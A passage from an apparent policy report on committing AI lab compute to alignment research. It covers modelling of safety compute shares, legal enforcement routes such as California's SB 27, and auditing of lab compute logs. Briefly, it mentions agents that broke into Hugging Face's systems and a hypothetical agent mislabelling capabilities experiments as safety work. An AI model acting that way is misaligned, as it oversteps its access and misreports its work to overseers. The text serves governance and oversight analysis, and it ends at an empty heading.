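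Gan also assumes that better models make capabilities research ten times as productive but don't help safety research at all. That is implausible in a takeoff where agents do both. The AI Futures Project's objection to constant caps assumes nearly the opposite, that time is most valuable late in the takeoff. For the safety share to rise relative to the customers' share, safety research would have to become at least 3.2 times as productive over the takeoff, and its productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month while the share was rising. A tenfold gain would meet the first condition but might still not make up for the protection lost by waiting.

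*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) more directly tests the case for waiting, using nearly the same model. A lab pauses capabilities research for 12 months, moves that compute to safety, and then continues as before. The table shows the best month to begin the pause if safety research becomes more productive, or if half of what the lab learns at the start is obsolete by the end.

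| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 44 points | 44 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9 | 45 points | 48 points |

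Waiting is worthwhile only with both changes, and even then a lab that pauses at once loses only about 3 points. Waiting too long is worse. If safety knowledge keeps all its value and research gets no more productive, a short pause that begins after about month 17 raises the risk, because the lab has a very dangerous model during the pause and little left to protect against.

The argument for giving safety research compute early is therefore fairly strong, but the argument for cutting its share to 5 percent at the end is not, because it assumes that late safety research is no better than early research. A drafter could start the safety share high and keep it there, accepting a somewhat larger loss to customers in case late research turns out to be better.

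"Early" here means from the moment AI fully automates software engineering. A floor that starts at 5 percent and rises in steps fits this if it reaches its full level by then. If it only starts to rise then, the safety team will have its smallest share when, according to Gan, the compute is most useful.

### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

A lab or government has to choose a share without knowing how productive safety research will be. To find out how much worse this ignorance makes the outcome, Gan sets up 13 possible worlds. In some, safety research is a quarter, half, or one and a half times as productive as assumed. In others, old knowledge loses value, larger amounts of compute help more, danger continues after the takeoff, or safety research also advances capabilities.

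The regulator must pick one constant split for all 13 worlds. For each possible split, Gan compares the risk in each world with the risk under that world's best split, and chooses the split whose largest gap is smallest. If all freed chips can later serve customers, this split is 50 percent for capabilities, 14.5 percent for safety and 35.5 percent for customers.

| World | Risk without a commitment | Risk with the fixed split | Extra risk from not knowing |
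|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | None |
| As assumed | 75.0% | 58.1% | None |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | None |
| As assumed, but safety research also advances capabilities | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 points |

In the ten worlds where safety research doesn't advance capabilities, the split is within 0.15 points of the best choice, even if no freed chips can serve customers. This is because the productivity of safety research doesn't affect how fast capabilities advance or what customers lose, so the regulator can choose from the same splits in all ten worlds. The best of these splits in one world is also best, or nearly so, in the others.

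If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the commitment removes hardly any risk, but no other feasible split would do much better. So a drafter who doesn't know whether alignment research will succeed can still choose a share, though nobody should expect a particular result from it.

Gan assumes a capability spillover rate of 0.2, the same as the AI Futures Project. Customers then get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose. A regulator who knew this would take even more compute from them for safety, and the risk would fall by another 5.4 points. When Gan changes other assumptions, such as the lab's research share, a regulator who doesn't know about the change misses a larger reduction, of 7 to 11 points.

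In this model, raising the safety floor is a better response to spillover than the more obvious one of lowering it, because Gan's regulator limits what customers lose and doesn't try to slow capabilities for its own sake. If a commitment also has a cap, spillover works against the cap, and the drafter has to decide which goal comes first. With or without a cap, it seems worth including a clause that lets the parties revise the share once auditors have measured spillover. Learning how productive safety research is would help much less with this choice.

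### Risk numbers and the danger after a takeoff

Readers are most likely to quote the paper's fall from 75 to 51 percent, but it is the least reliable of the paper's numbers. The first column of figures below gives the threshold with a budget of 11.5 percent, and the second gives the risk under the best plan that takes compute only from customers.

| What changes | Threshold | Risk with early safety compute |
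|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 51% |
| Full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75% | 63.5% | 14% |
| Full-speed risk is 10% | 63.5% | 5% |
| A year's pause would lower the risk to 30% instead of 40% | 64.5% | 43% |
| A year's pause would lower it only to 50% | 62.0% | 58% |
| The takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% | 25% |

Scaling all the danger up or down does not change the threshold, because the comparison between sources depends only on how much hazard each one removes relative to the other. Someone who thinks 75 percent is far too high can therefore still use this part of the analysis. Gan takes the 25 percent from a group of forecasters who estimated the chance of AI takeover by 2100, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Early safety compute roughly halves the risk in those cases, but only because Gan assumes safety research is equally productive in them.

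If safety research is only a tenth as productive as assumed, the threshold falls to 38 percent, and customers should give up the compute even if they can't use more later. Slowing down then mostly means spending longer with dangerous models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that if safety research achieves nothing, cutting capabilities research to 7.7 percent and raising safety research to 25 percent would increase the risk of catastrophe by about 5 points. A drafter who wants to take compute from capabilities research therefore needs at least some confidence that safety research works.

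The model also assumes that danger ends when the takeoff does, on the theory that an AI system that is better than any human expert and still under control could align its successors. If the final AI system instead stays as dangerous as it was, and only growing safety knowledge reduces the danger, the threshold rises only slightly, to 65.8 percent, so the choice of source stays the same. But the total risk with the fixed split from the previous section is then over 99 percent, so the takeoff can no longer be expected to be much safer.

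### When other labs are racing

In Gan's single-lab model, rivals appear only as a fixed limit on delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models three labs racing for a commercial prize. Each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger it creates.

Suppose that every lab must give 25 percent of its compute to safety. If they all kept capabilities research at 50 percent, the risk in the model would be about 46 percent. But better safety makes speed less dangerous, so the labs raise capabilities research to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The risk then falls only to 53.6 percent, because the extra capabilities research cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

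Real labs would probably respond less strongly, since labs in this model earn nothing from customers during the race and lose nothing by dropping them. The direction of the response is still plausible, so a floor could leave customers with far less compute than the drafter intended. A minimum share for customers alongside the safety floor would prevent this.

A lab that slows down alone also reduces the risk much less than all the labs would by slowing down together. If one of the three cuts capabilities research from 50 percent to 10, its rivals cut theirs only to 46 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 68 percent. If all three cut to 10 percent, the risk falls to 52 percent. The lab acting alone achieves about 30 percent of that reduction and gives up much of its chance of winning the prize.

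A lab that takes compute for safety research from its customers loses revenue but doesn't fall behind its competitors. Customers are therefore a more realistic source than capabilities research when one lab makes a voluntary pledge. Capabilities research becomes a better source when a rule binds every leading lab, because slowing down then doesn't put any of them behind the others.

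## Making the commitment binding

When a rival releases a better model, the executives who promised compute to safety research will be tempted to take that compute back. Whether they can depends on who can stop them, what they would lose by breaking the promise, and how easily they can withdraw the promise before breaking it.

| Form of commitment | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs | How the lab can withdraw |
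|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Staff, customers and the press | Mostly reputation | Announce a change, or stop mentioning it |
| Safety framework under California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Publish a new version with reasons |
| Securities filing | Investors and the securities regulator | Fines, and damages for investors' losses | Change the next filing |
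| Board or trust | Directors or trustees | Executives' jobs | Board vote, or a change to the trust |
| Contract | The other party | Damages or a court order | Get the other party's consent, or pay |
| Compute held by an outside body | The body that holds it | The lab has already given up the chips | Wait for the term to end |
| Agreement among labs | The other labs | Rivals stop complying too | Give notice |
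| Statute | The state, through the courts | Fines and court orders | Persuade legislators to change the law |

### Public pledges

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent, which runs until July 2027, appears to be the only pledge from a large lab that specifies how much compute will go to safety.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published two essays on slowing AI development in 2026, and neither seems to promise a minimum share of compute for safety. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. That month the company reported that safety work used about 6 percent of its R&D compute. The September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside each lab, coordination among labs in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The November essay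 proposes five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing. Neither the steps nor the principles include a minimum share of compute for safety.

Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with some. Outsiders can easily check a promise like that, but not a compute commitment, because they can't see how a lab uses its chips.

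Amodei argues that public commitments spread through what the November essay calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, is less hopeful. Adler said at a December press conference that labs mostly skip basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind" (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

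Both could be right, since recruiting pressure should work best for practices that are cheap and visible. A large safety share is expensive, and recruits can't see it unless the lab publishes it. A lab that wants rivals to copy its pledge should therefore publish the figure every month so that recruits can compare labs.

Consumer-protection law bans deceptive claims, but a regulator would have to show that the pledge misled customers about something that mattered to them. That would be difficult when most customers have never heard of the pledge.

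### Safety frameworks under SB 53 and the EU code

California's SB 53 can give a pledge some legal force. The law, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also implement it or face civil penalties, according to the legal database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

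A lab could write its compute share into the framework it publishes under SB 53. If it then gave safety less compute than it promised, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. The lab would also break the law if it made a materially false claim that it was following the framework. But SB 53 doesn't require a compute share, and a lab can remove one by publishing a new version of the framework with its reasons, which a sensible lab would do before it fell short.

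Even this disclosure requirement would have helped when OpenAI broadened its 2023 pledge. If the original wording had been in a framework under SB 53, the company would have had to publish the revision and a justification within 30 days.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But under all such laws, a lab has more legal exposure if it writes down a precise number than if it promises "appropriate" resources, so its lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording.

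"Appropriate" is also the standard in the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under its safety chapter, management should ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute, but the code gives no percentage. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to manage systemic risk whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

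For a lab with $50 billion in revenue, a 3 percent penalty would be $1.5 billion, a much more serious threat than $1 million. But a breach would be hard to prove. A lab that gives safety 4 percent of its compute can argue that this is appropriate, and there is no official figure to judge it against. The Commission could make the duty far more useful by asking each lab to explain how it chose its share.

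### Investors and boards

Once a lab sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over false statements about its compute. US law is especially strict about a company's first public share sale, where the company can be liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement even if nobody intended to deceive. A statement such as "alignment research used 8 percent of our compute last year" is specific enough to be false, unlike "we are deeply committed to safety."

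Investors who sue under securities law recover what they lost on their shares. If a lab moves chips from safety to capabilities and its models improve, the share price might well go up, leaving them no loss to recover. Securities law therefore mostly protects the accuracy of the lab's stated compute commitment. It gives investors little reason to complain that the commitment is too low, and the lab can always announce a lower one for next year.

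Directors can order executives to restore the compute and dismiss them if they refuse. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 but had to reverse the decision, which shows the limits of this power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors, which gives people without a financial stake some influence, but choosing directors is a slow way to settle a dispute over compute.

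A board that wants a say in day-to-day allocation needs a narrower power. For example, its rules could reserve a share of compute for alignment research by default and require a recorded vote before anyone uses that share for other work. Executives would then have to ask for an exception, whereas at OpenAI the safety team had to ask for extra capacity. The rule would protect the safety team from impatient executives, but a majority of directors could still repeal it.

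Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million in its stock sue to enforce that balance. But a judge is very unlikely to decide that the purpose requires 12 percent of the chips for alignment research rather than 6.

### Contracts and compute outside the lab

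A contract gives somebody outside the lab a right to the compute. Suppose a lab agrees to give a safety nonprofit 2 percent of its chip-hours each month. If it delivers only 1 percent, the nonprofit can sue.

If the lab breaks the contract, a court would usually award money, but the nonprofit's financial loss may be small or hard to prove. The contract can fix the damages in advance, but American courts won't enforce a sum that is far out of proportion to the likely loss. A safer contract would require the lab to make up missed chip-hours within a month or pay for the same amount of computing elsewhere. The two parties can also agree to drop the contract, and a nonprofit that depends on the lab for its funding might agree too easily. Giving a second organisation its own right to enforce the contract would help.

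The lab could instead hand over the compute at the start by buying a year of cloud capacity in the outside body's name. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, 1 percent of its compute would cost about $100 million a quarter. After the transfer, the lab couldn't reclaim the capacity just because a training run was late.

This is the strongest voluntary route, but chips outside the lab can't replace compute inside it. Much of the most valuable alignment research needs unreleased models, and a lab has good security reasons not to copy those to another organisation's machines. An outside body could hold the right to assign a block of the lab's compute while the work stays inside the lab. That body would then depend on the lab's engineers to run the jobs, so it would need access to records showing whether they did.

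### Agreements among labs

If all the leading labs made the same commitment, none would lose ground to the others by keeping it. Each could enforce it by threatening to leave if the others cheated. But competing companies aren't free to agree on limits to their research. In the September essay, Amodei writes that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

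In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can face criminal fines of up to $100 million, and injured customers can claim three times their losses. Two cases show why labs might worry. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and labs would have to make a similar argument to defend a joint slowdown.

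A safety floor should be easier to defend in court than a cap on capabilities research, because the labs would be agreeing to do more safety research and each could choose whether to reassign existing chips or buy more. A court would still ask whether the floor was a disguised limit on new products. The labs should also send their compute figures to an outside auditor rather than to each other, because exchanging detailed plans can itself cause legal trouble.

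The government can reduce the antitrust risk. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a proposed agreement, although customers could still sue. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement that gives companies a defence against antitrust claims. Legislators can avoid the problem by imposing the same duty on each lab, since the labs then don't need an agreement.

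Governments could make a similar agreement, with each passing rules for its own labs. An American commitment alone would leave out foreign labs, which is a serious gap given the estimate that China would catch up in about a year. But a government could leave a treaty just as a lab could leave a pact, and Amodei, who proposes global coordination, stresses that compliance would be hard to verify.

### What California's SB 27 would require

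State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. It would be the first law to limit how AI labs divide their compute, and it would let the state set the kind of minimum for safety work that labs have declined to promise.

| Date | What would start |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2027 | Cap on R&D compute, and waiting period for new models |
| July 2027 | State power to set a minimum for safety compute and other limits on AI progress |
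| October 1, 2028 | Compulsory independent verification of labs' reports |

The cap limits the percentage of compute that a lab may use for frontier AI R&D. It covers training, experiments and running research agents, according to Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage.

The waiting period starts when a lab last changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The length of the period is also left blank. Until it ends, the lab may evaluate the model, offer it to customers or use it for safety and security. The lab may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make material improvements to how the lab designs and trains AI. It may train the model further, but doing so would restart the waiting period, which gives the lab a reason to finish a model properly instead of constantly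 adjusting it.

This rule could also help alignment research. If safety teams may use a new model at once and capabilities teams must wait 60 days, the safety teams have better agents for two months. If the lab produces a new model every two months, the safety teams are always about one model ahead. A safety share of 4 percent would then provide more capable research labour without any more chips. The advantage depends on whether regulators count alignment research as "safety and security", so a drafter should make this explicit.

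Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, has proposed requiring labs to make a model public before using it for their own AI research. Mowshowitz fears that this would create perverse incentives. For instance, a lab in a hurry to use a model internally could release it before testing was complete.

Both limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", which is one that has trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier R&D, including staff, in the past 12 months. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). SB 53 sets a higher threshold for a frontier model, $10^{26}$ operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act*.

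SB 27 would let the California Office of Emergency Services require, from July 2027, a minimum share of compute for what Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) calls risk mitigation. The office would not have to set a minimum, so the bill would cap capabilities research by default but protect safety research only if officials chose to. No minimum would apply for at least the first three months of the cap, so a lab that had to cut R&D in April could take some of the cut from its safety team.

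The commitment also needs to define "risk mitigation" narrowly enough that a lab can't meet the minimum with misuse classifiers and monitoring. The amount of compute reserved also depends on what the minimum is a percentage of. In Dean and Larsen's example lab, a 20 percent minimum that applied only to capabilities and safety R&D would reserve about 14 percent of the lab's total compute.

The office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, Focal News reports. If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, it would grow by 41 percent between reviews. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing limits of its own. These requirements protect labs from arbitrary decisions but also give them grounds to challenge a limit in court.

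Labs would also have to publish monthly reports on what their best models can do and how they divide compute among risk mitigation, R&D and customers. The reports would include employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work.

### The supporters' case and the defects they list

Becker argues that competition is pushing labs to move faster than they can check their own systems. The sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is not waiting for Congress to act, and the Secure AI Project. Thomas Woodside, the project's co-founder, says AI could begin fully improving itself in 2027, which leaves little time to get a law right.

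Lifland and colleagues' optimistic estimate is that SB 27 could gain a year's delay. They say this would be useful for safety research, preventing a few people from gaining too much power, and negotiating a longer slowdown nationally or internationally. But they also list serious defects in the bill.

Lifland and colleagues' first concern is the exemption for models trained with less than $10^{25}$ operations, which a big lab could easily use. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision labs commonly use for training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, $10^{25}$ operations take roughly 7 million H100-hours. A lab with 1 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could train such a model in about 17 days, then use it for AI research without any waiting period. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, and the waiting period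 seems unlikely to do much unless that happens.

The exemption also affects which labs are covered, because only R&D on models above the threshold counts towards the $1 billion. The largest labs would struggle to avoid coverage this way. If 68 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to R&D on such models, Anthropic would pass $1 billion in two weeks. A smaller lab that was catching up quickly might avoid coverage.

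Their other main worry is timing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works with the group, has a median forecast of May 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and the others' medians are later that year. Even starting on April 1 might be too late. Legislators could also fill in the blanks with limits that are too weak.

The verification date looks even worse, because for the first 18 months of the cap, no independent party would have to check a lab's figures and the regulator would have no power to audit them. Press accounts that describe the monthly reports as independently verified leave out this gap.

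Labs could also change the share they report by choosing how to count, because the bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer pick the method. Suppose a lab has 50 older chips and 50 newer ones. Both types do the same number of operations at one level of precision, but the newer chips do twice as many at another. If the lab runs all its R&D on the older chips, the R&D share is 50 percent at the first precision and 33 percent at the second. The lab can report 33 percent without moving any work between chips. A common conversion table, like Epoch AI's, would remove most of this freedom.

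Another gap is outsourced research. A startup could use a big lab's newest model for AI research without any wait, because its use would count as serving customers. The results could then reach the lab. Lifland and colleagues add that the definition of the waiting period may be too vague to enforce and that the penalties may be too weak.

### What $1 million a day buys

SB 27 sets fines of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. Only the attorney general could seek them, and the bill includes no criminal penalties.

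Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending is a little under $110 million a day. Each percentage point therefore costs about $1.1 million a day, slightly more than the fixed fine. The table assumes a lab with the same spending, the compute shares in Dean and Larsen's example, and annual revenue of $50 billion.

| Rule the lab ignores | Compute it keeps using | Cost of that compute per day | $1 million fine as a share of that cost | Daily fine needed to match, as a share of annual revenue |
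|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% safety floor, stays at 4% | 16 points | $17 million | 6% | 0.035% |
| 20% capabilities cap, stays at 66% | 46 points | $50 million | 2% | 0.10% |

A fine of $1 million a day would be small enough for a company to pay it and ignore the rule. After another year of fourfold growth in Anthropic's compute spending, the fine would equal less than a quarter of one percent of that spending. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, with no daily multiplier, which is about what Anthropic spends on compute in 13 minutes.

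The percentage of revenue, which the bill leaves blank, is therefore one of its most important numbers. Even the amounts in the last column are too low. A lab short of compute values its chips at more than they cost, particularly if they might determine who leads the field. The fine must also be twice as large to deter a lab that expects to get away with half of its violations.

The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. An order would probably be more effective than a fine, which a lab can budget for, because executives who defy a court order risk being held in contempt. The court would have to act before the takeoff was over, however. Bonta has shown some willingness to go to court, having sued OpenAI in November over the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

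### Objections and prospects

Some of the first reactions from individual lab employees were friendly. Mowshowitz (*RTFB*, 2026) reports that Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI welcomed SB 27 and its companion bill, AB 1, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped Google would support them. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has called for governments to define the limits of safe AI development in law in 2027, though that isn't an endorsement of a compute cap.

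Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its fractional compute caps. There is good reason to be wary of such caps, because they can treat labs that do the same amount of research differently. Suppose two labs each use 100,000 chips for R&D, but one uses another 400,000 for customers and the other only 50,000. Their R&D shares are 20 and 67 percent. A 20 percent cap would not affect the first lab but would force the second to cut its research compute by 70 percent. The cap would favour companies that already have many customers. It would also reward a lab for adding customer traffic of little value, since every four extra chips for customers would allow one more for research.

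A limit on the absolute amount of R&D compute would treat those two labs equally, but it would constrain a lab with inefficient chips or methods more. Someone would also have to keep revising the limit.

Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but would not have a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. That risk remains. The Office of Emergency Services would have to make technical judgments every quarter about a handful of extremely wealthy companies, and nobody has yet worked out what independent evaluation will cost. Mowshowitz rejects the objection, which some critics will raise, that rules for big labs protect them from competition, because the restrictions fall only on the leading labs. That seems right for startups, but less clearly so for a well-funded lab with few customers.

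SB 27's immediate problem is timing. The legislative session starts in earnest on January 4, 2027, less than three months before the cap is due to begin. California bills normally take effect the following January. To take effect sooner, a bill needs a two-thirds vote or another special route (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. At that pace, SB 27 would become law at the end of August 2027.

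To answer opponents of SB 53, legislators also dropped independent audits from the bill, raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A compute rule would be hard to sustain without audits or adjustable limits. An earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, passed both chambers in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

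Congress could override a California law. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would block state rules on AI model development for three years, though nobody had introduced the bill by early December. A drafter who relies on SB 27 alone could easily end up with nothing in force during 2027.

### Moving first

Without a law, each lab has a reason to wait for the others. A lab that slows down alone could lose the race and would reduce the risk of catastrophe far less than a joint slowdown would, as Gan's racing model illustrates.

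A lab can avoid that danger by signing a conditional commitment, in which it promises to raise its safety share once named rivals have made the same promise. It loses nothing if they refuse, and the commitments all take effect when the last lab signs. Many treaties work like this. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

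The leading lab loses ground only to labs that haven't signed. If every lab's research slows to half its previous pace, a rival that was one month behind needs two months to reach the leader's current position.

If the agreement takes effect only when all the leading labs sign, any one of them can block it. If two out of three are enough, the third can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. A matching rule partly avoids these problems by raising the commitments in steps. Each lab could promise to keep its safety share 4 points above the lowest share that any rival reported a month earlier, up to 20 percent. Three labs that started at 4 percent would reach 8 percent in the first month and 20 percent in the fourth. If one of them stayed at 4 percent, the others would stop at 8 percent.

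Conditions can also weaken a commitment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If other labs adopted similar clauses, the least careful lab could cause all of them to loosen their rules. A conditional commitment of compute to safety should therefore include a minimum share that applies whatever rivals do.

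The compute for that minimum should come out of the share used to serve customers, as with any pledge a lab makes alone. The example lab could unconditionally promise 8 percent of its compute to alignment research, cutting the customer share from 19 percent to 15. It could promise to move another 12 points from capabilities research to alignment if its rivals did the same. That would slow its own research by 10 to 18 percent, depending on how strongly research responds to compute, but its rivals would slow down too.

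A conditional commitment would need to name the rival labs, define safety compute the same way for all of them, and specify what counts as evidence of compliance. It should also require a lab to give notice before leaving. Sixty days would give the others time to respond, but a lab that could leave at once could prepare in secret and return to full speed before anyone noticed. Because each lab's duty depends on what the others are doing, the commitment also needs reliable figures from every lab that signs it.

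## Checking that the commitment is kept

A lab calculates its safety share from its own records, so rivals, regulators and recruits have little reason to trust the figure until someone independent checks it. The most detailed plan for such checks is the verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular report of how a lab used its compute that an outside auditor confirms. No lab appears to have published one. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development, except switching off the chips, needs these records. Without them, a lab could ignore a waiting period or a monitoring rule on machines nobody was watching.

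### From job logs to a published share

Dean and Larsen propose that each lab keep a database with an entry for every job. Each entry would include the chip type, the chip-hours and the time window, along with other details that depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | Who the entry names | What else the lab records |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
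| Serving customers | The customer's account | Model, amount of text, transcript, and whether the lab later trains on it |
| Internal use of models | The internal account | Model, amount of text, transcript, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, amount of text, transcript, and the job it watches |

The links between jobs become important once agents do the research. Suppose an agent on a capabilities project starts 40 experiments under the safety team's name. An auditor who checked only the owner would count all 40 as safety research, but the link to the agent would show that they came from the capabilities project.

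The lab then converts the chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs using AI classifiers and human reviewers. It has to estimate idle compute separately, because an idle chip leaves no entry in the log. A lab with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 31.2 million, the other 2.4 million (about 7 percent) were either idle or spent on unlogged work. Electricity records would help tell the two apart, since a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one.

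Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Each disclosure would give the shares, the methods, the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, the random sample of about 30 projects and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. One big training run could distort the shares over two weeks, so a commitment should probably apply to the quarterly average.

Dean and Larsen also want labs to publish their figures through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They think the safety framework required by California's SB 53 would be enough at first, followed later by financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect the penalties to make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully themselves. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

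### Visible compute and hidden compute

According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the lab used its recorded compute as it claimed and that the lab has no unrecorded compute. How much each task matters depends on whether the commitment is a floor or a cap.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, hides 10 of them and uses those 10 for capabilities research. A 5 percent safety floor on the 90 reported units requires 4.5 units of safety compute, or 4.5 percent of the real total. Under a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, the lab can use 13.5 of its reported units and all 10 hidden ones, or 23.5 percent of the real total. Hidden compute can therefore seriously weaken a cap but weakens a floor only slightly. A floor is more vulnerable to mislabelled work.

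Auditors can test for mislabelling by sampling projects at random. Finding no mislabelled projects in a sample of 30 suggests that less than a tenth of the safety category's compute is mislabelled, or at most half a percentage point on a 5 percent floor. If auditors sampled 30 projects every two weeks and found none mislabelled for a year, they would have checked 780 projects, and the limit would fall below half of one percent of the safety category. But these limits cover only mislabelling that auditors would recognise. If auditors miss half of all mislabelling, both limits double.

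Auditors can't find hidden compute by sampling, because they can only sample what is on the list. They need records that the lab doesn't control, such as cloud companies' invoices, chip makers' sales and electricity bills. One percent of Anthropic's compute costs about $100 million a quarter, which would be difficult to keep out of a listed company's accounts. Looking for buildings is less reliable, because one percent of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had in 2025 is 19 megawatts, and a single ordinary data centre could use that much.

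The right to visit sites would still help. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes that, under an international agreement, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion. A compute commitment could include a milder inspection right that covers any building where the lab owns or rents chips.

Auditors can also work backwards from a finished product, such as the lab's newest model, and try to trace each dataset, major code change and set of starting weights to a logged job. Anything without a matching job came from compute outside the log. This check would reveal even compute that a partner provided for free and that never appeared in the accounts.

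### Loopholes, signs and remedies

Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on their own procedure, five on the logging and two on the classification. The two classification attacks, using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work, are among those that worry them most, because both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the lab is doing neither.

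The table covers the main kinds of loophole. The signs and remedies are suggestions, based on what an auditor could find in the log.

| Loophole | How it works | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside compute | A partner does the research, or the lab's staff use a rival's models for it | Datasets or code with no logged job behind them | Count compute that others use on the lab's behalf |
| Misclassified work | Capabilities experiments use the safety budget | An auditor who can't see the lab's labels puts much less work in the safety category | Use the auditor's labels, with a right of appeal |
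| Customer use that feeds training | The lab generates training data on compute that counts as serving customers | Accounts that use many chips and pay very little | Count it as capabilities research once the lab trains on it |
| Favourable chip conversion | The lab gives the safety team old chips and counts them like new ones | The safety share falls sharply under a different conversion | Use a fixed table from someone other than the lab |

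Customer traffic is the hardest of these to inspect because some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the lab promises not to keep their text. For these customers, the log contains the account, model, chips and amount of text, but no transcript. A lab that wanted to disguise research could run it through such an account. The auditor would have to check that the account belongs to a real business that pays normal prices.

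The way a lab converts between chip types can badly distort a small safety share. Suppose a lab has 90,000 H100s and gives its safety team 10,000 A100s, which are about a third as fast. The team has 10 percent of the chips but only 3.6 percent of the compute. Even a fair conversion table can't be exact, because different workloads depend on different aspects of a chip's performance. An H200 performs as many operations a second as an H100 but moves data from memory about 40 percent faster, so it is better for running agents than its rating suggests.

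Common standards would remove some of these choices from the labs. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose seven principles meant to limit gaming, avoid discouraging safety work and give consistent results across companies and countries. If small jobs are exempt, a lab could also split a large job into pieces that each fall below the limit. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring and, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, derive a way to detect it using information that cloud providers could realistically have. A simpler defence is to apply the exemption to a project's total compute instead of to each job.

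### What an error of 6 percent would mean

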